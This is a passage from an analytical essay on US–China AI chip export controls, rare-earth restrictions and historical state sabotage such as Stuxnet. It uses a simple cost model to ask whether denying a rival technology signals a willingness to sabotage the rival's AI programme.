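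Beijing first allowed deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips in August, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. American licences allowed each buyer up to about 100,000 chips, but China required buyers to keep most of them outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and around 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong, as AsiaOne reports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips and related products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

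China was therefore refusing chips that the United States was willing to sell. This hurts Nvidia, but it also slows Chinese AI companies, which are short of computing power. The most likely reason is that Beijing wants Chinese firms to buy Chinese chips. Suppose that importing chips would add 10 to China's output this year but take away orders that would improve domestic chips enough to add 3 a year for five years. Refusing the imports then gives up 10 to gain 15, which is worthwhile even if China's λ is zero. China also becomes less exposed to the next American ban.

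Chinese commentators argued before the September summit that more American curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). If they are right, the v in the calculation shrinks over time and the lost sales do not come back.

In 2025 China also restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors, electronics and weapons. Its exporters lost fairly small sales, while foreign factories faced shortages that could stop production, so g/v was very low. The restrictions were also useful in bargaining. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced in November that China would "effectively eliminate" them and stop retaliating against American chip makers. China itself announced a one-year suspension of its newest controls, so it could still use them again. Its readiness to trade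 the controls away suggests that keeping American factories short of materials was not its main aim.

These are rough judgements of what each step cost and how positional a government would have to be to take it:

| Step | Cost to the state that took it | Cost to the target | λ that would make it sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| American controls, October 2022 | Sales of chips and especially of chip-making machines | The best AI chips and the means of making them | Low to moderate |
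| Halt to H20 sales, April 2025 | Billions in lost sales and unusable stock | A weaker chip, partly replaceable | Fairly high |
| H20 sales again, July 2025, and H200 sales, 2026 | Part of its lead in computing power | None | Low, or higher if refusing would bring retaliation |
| Chinese rare-earth controls, 2025 | Small export sales | Shortages in important industries | Low, or zero as a bargaining threat |
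| Chinese limits on the H200, 2026 | Less computing power now | Lost sales for Nvidia | Zero, if domestic chips improve enough |
| American rule on remote access, November 2026 | Some sales and more paperwork | Rented computing power | Low to moderate |

### From denial to damage

Governments have also sabotaged technology in the Soviet Union and Iran. In a 1996 article for the CIA's journal, the former White House official Gus Weiss described how the United States learned what technology Soviet spies were trying to steal and let them obtain faulty versions. He wrote that defective chips ended up in Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines on a gas pipeline. The plan harmed only what the Soviet Union stole, which left it little ground for complaint, so the risk from retaliation was low. A later claim that the operation caused an enormous pipeline explosion is disputed.

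Stuxnet, a malicious computer program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges that Iran was using to enrich uranium. Journalists and security researchers attributed it to the United States and Israel, although neither has officially admitted responsibility. It may have disabled about 1,000 centrifuges, but Iran replaced them within months. The United States had already spent years trying to stop Iran from buying nuclear technology, and it was probably willing to use sabotage as well.

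Two differences from Chinese AI made sabotaging Iran's nuclear programme more attractive. The main danger was a bomb, which would have been worth little to anyone but Iran, so the attackers lost no benefits by sabotaging the programme. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

As of the end of 2025, nobody had publicly established that a state had sabotaged another state's AI programme. The best-known suspicious incident was a cyberattack on DeepSeek in January 2025, just as its chatbot became popular around the world. The company had to limit new registrations temporarily. Chinese security researchers traced some of the traffic to American internet addresses, but this does not show that the American government was involved, since attackers often work through computers in other countries.

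The lack of a proven case of sabotage is weak evidence that governments have held back. If each act had a 20 per cent chance of becoming public, there would be about a 50 per cent chance that three acts all stayed secret. Sabotage that made a training run fail might also look like an ordinary fault, even to the company affected.

### Whether denial shows a will to sabotage

A government can refuse to sell chips to a rival because it doesn't want the rival to have them, or only because it doesn't want to supply them itself. Sullivan mentioned the second reason when he spoke of stopping competitors from using American technology "against us or their own people". An official who objected only to American involvement in repression would have no reason to mind if China bought the same chips from Japan.

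The American government also tries to limit what other countries supply to China. It persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to limit exports of chip-making machines, and ABC News reports that one proposal in Congress would compel allies to match American restrictions. The rule on remote access applies to data centres in third countries. These measures are meant to leave China with less computing power, whoever supplies it, so the United States must have a λ above zero for advanced chips.

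A government that refuses to sell technology to China does not necessarily want to destroy what China already has. On the arithmetic alone, withholding 3 units and destroying 3 are each worth 1.5 to a state with a λ of 0.5. But a state that refuses a sale is using a right that every government claims, and it can sell again when the dispute is over. A state that destroys a data centre may kill people, start a war and give its rival a reason to attack its own data centres. If a state with a λ of 0.5 loses 1 unit by refusing to sell, and 1 unit plus an expected 0.7 from retaliation by committing sabotage, it will refuse to sell and leave the data centre alone.

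Some measures come close to the boundary between withholding technology and sabotaging it. The 2022 controls also stopped Americans from servicing machines in China's advanced chip factories. Without maintenance, these complicated machines eventually make bad chips or none, so their owners lose the use of equipment they have already bought. Chips that the seller could disable remotely would be even closer to sabotage. In July 2025 Chinese regulators asked Nvidia whether its H20 chip had such a feature, and the company denied that it did. Buyers who believe that foreign chips would make it easier to sabotage them later have another reason to prefer domestic ones.

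Denying technology to a rival is good evidence that a government cares about the rival's progress, but poor evidence that it would use sabotage. Nearly every government withholds weapons from its enemies, but far fewer are known to have wrecked an enemy's factories.

### Research spending and the talks of 2026

The United States has spent far more on developing its own technology than on running export controls. The CHIPS Act provided $52 billion for chip manufacturing and research, or about $10 billion a year if spread over five years. That is more than fifty times the 2024 budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which was about $191 million and covered controls on many goods besides chips.

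This comparison makes the United States look less positional than it is. The main cost of denial is companies' lost sales, and the charge Nvidia took on the H20 alone was over twenty times the agency's annual budget. A small budget also doesn't show that a government cares little about its rival. Once it has banned the most important exports, it may have little else useful to withhold, and even a government with a high λ would then spend the rest of its money on progress.

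The resumed sales are better evidence that λ has limits. Each licensed H200 strengthens a Chinese AI company, and the administration accepted this in return for revenue and better relations. In May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026).

After another summit in September, the two governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater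 Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it AI.

Even a vague channel could affect the incentive to sabotage. In the earlier retaliation example, A chose sabotage because B might well have blamed A even without an attack. Attacking therefore added only 0.28 to A's expected loss, less than the 0.5 needed to deter it. If discussing accidents cuts the chance that B wrongly blames A from 30 to 10 per cent, the added loss rises to 0.56 and A does not attack. But if the channel also halves the chance that a real attack leads to war, the added loss falls to 0.36 and A chooses sabotage again.

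Trump and Xi met again in November, in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

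Neither country loses any of its lead by promising to keep humans involved, so even a government that cares strongly about its relative position could make that promise. Sullivan seems to have wanted both a large lead and a safer rivalry. In an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said the Biden administration's policy had been to "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to keep the competition from turning into conflict.
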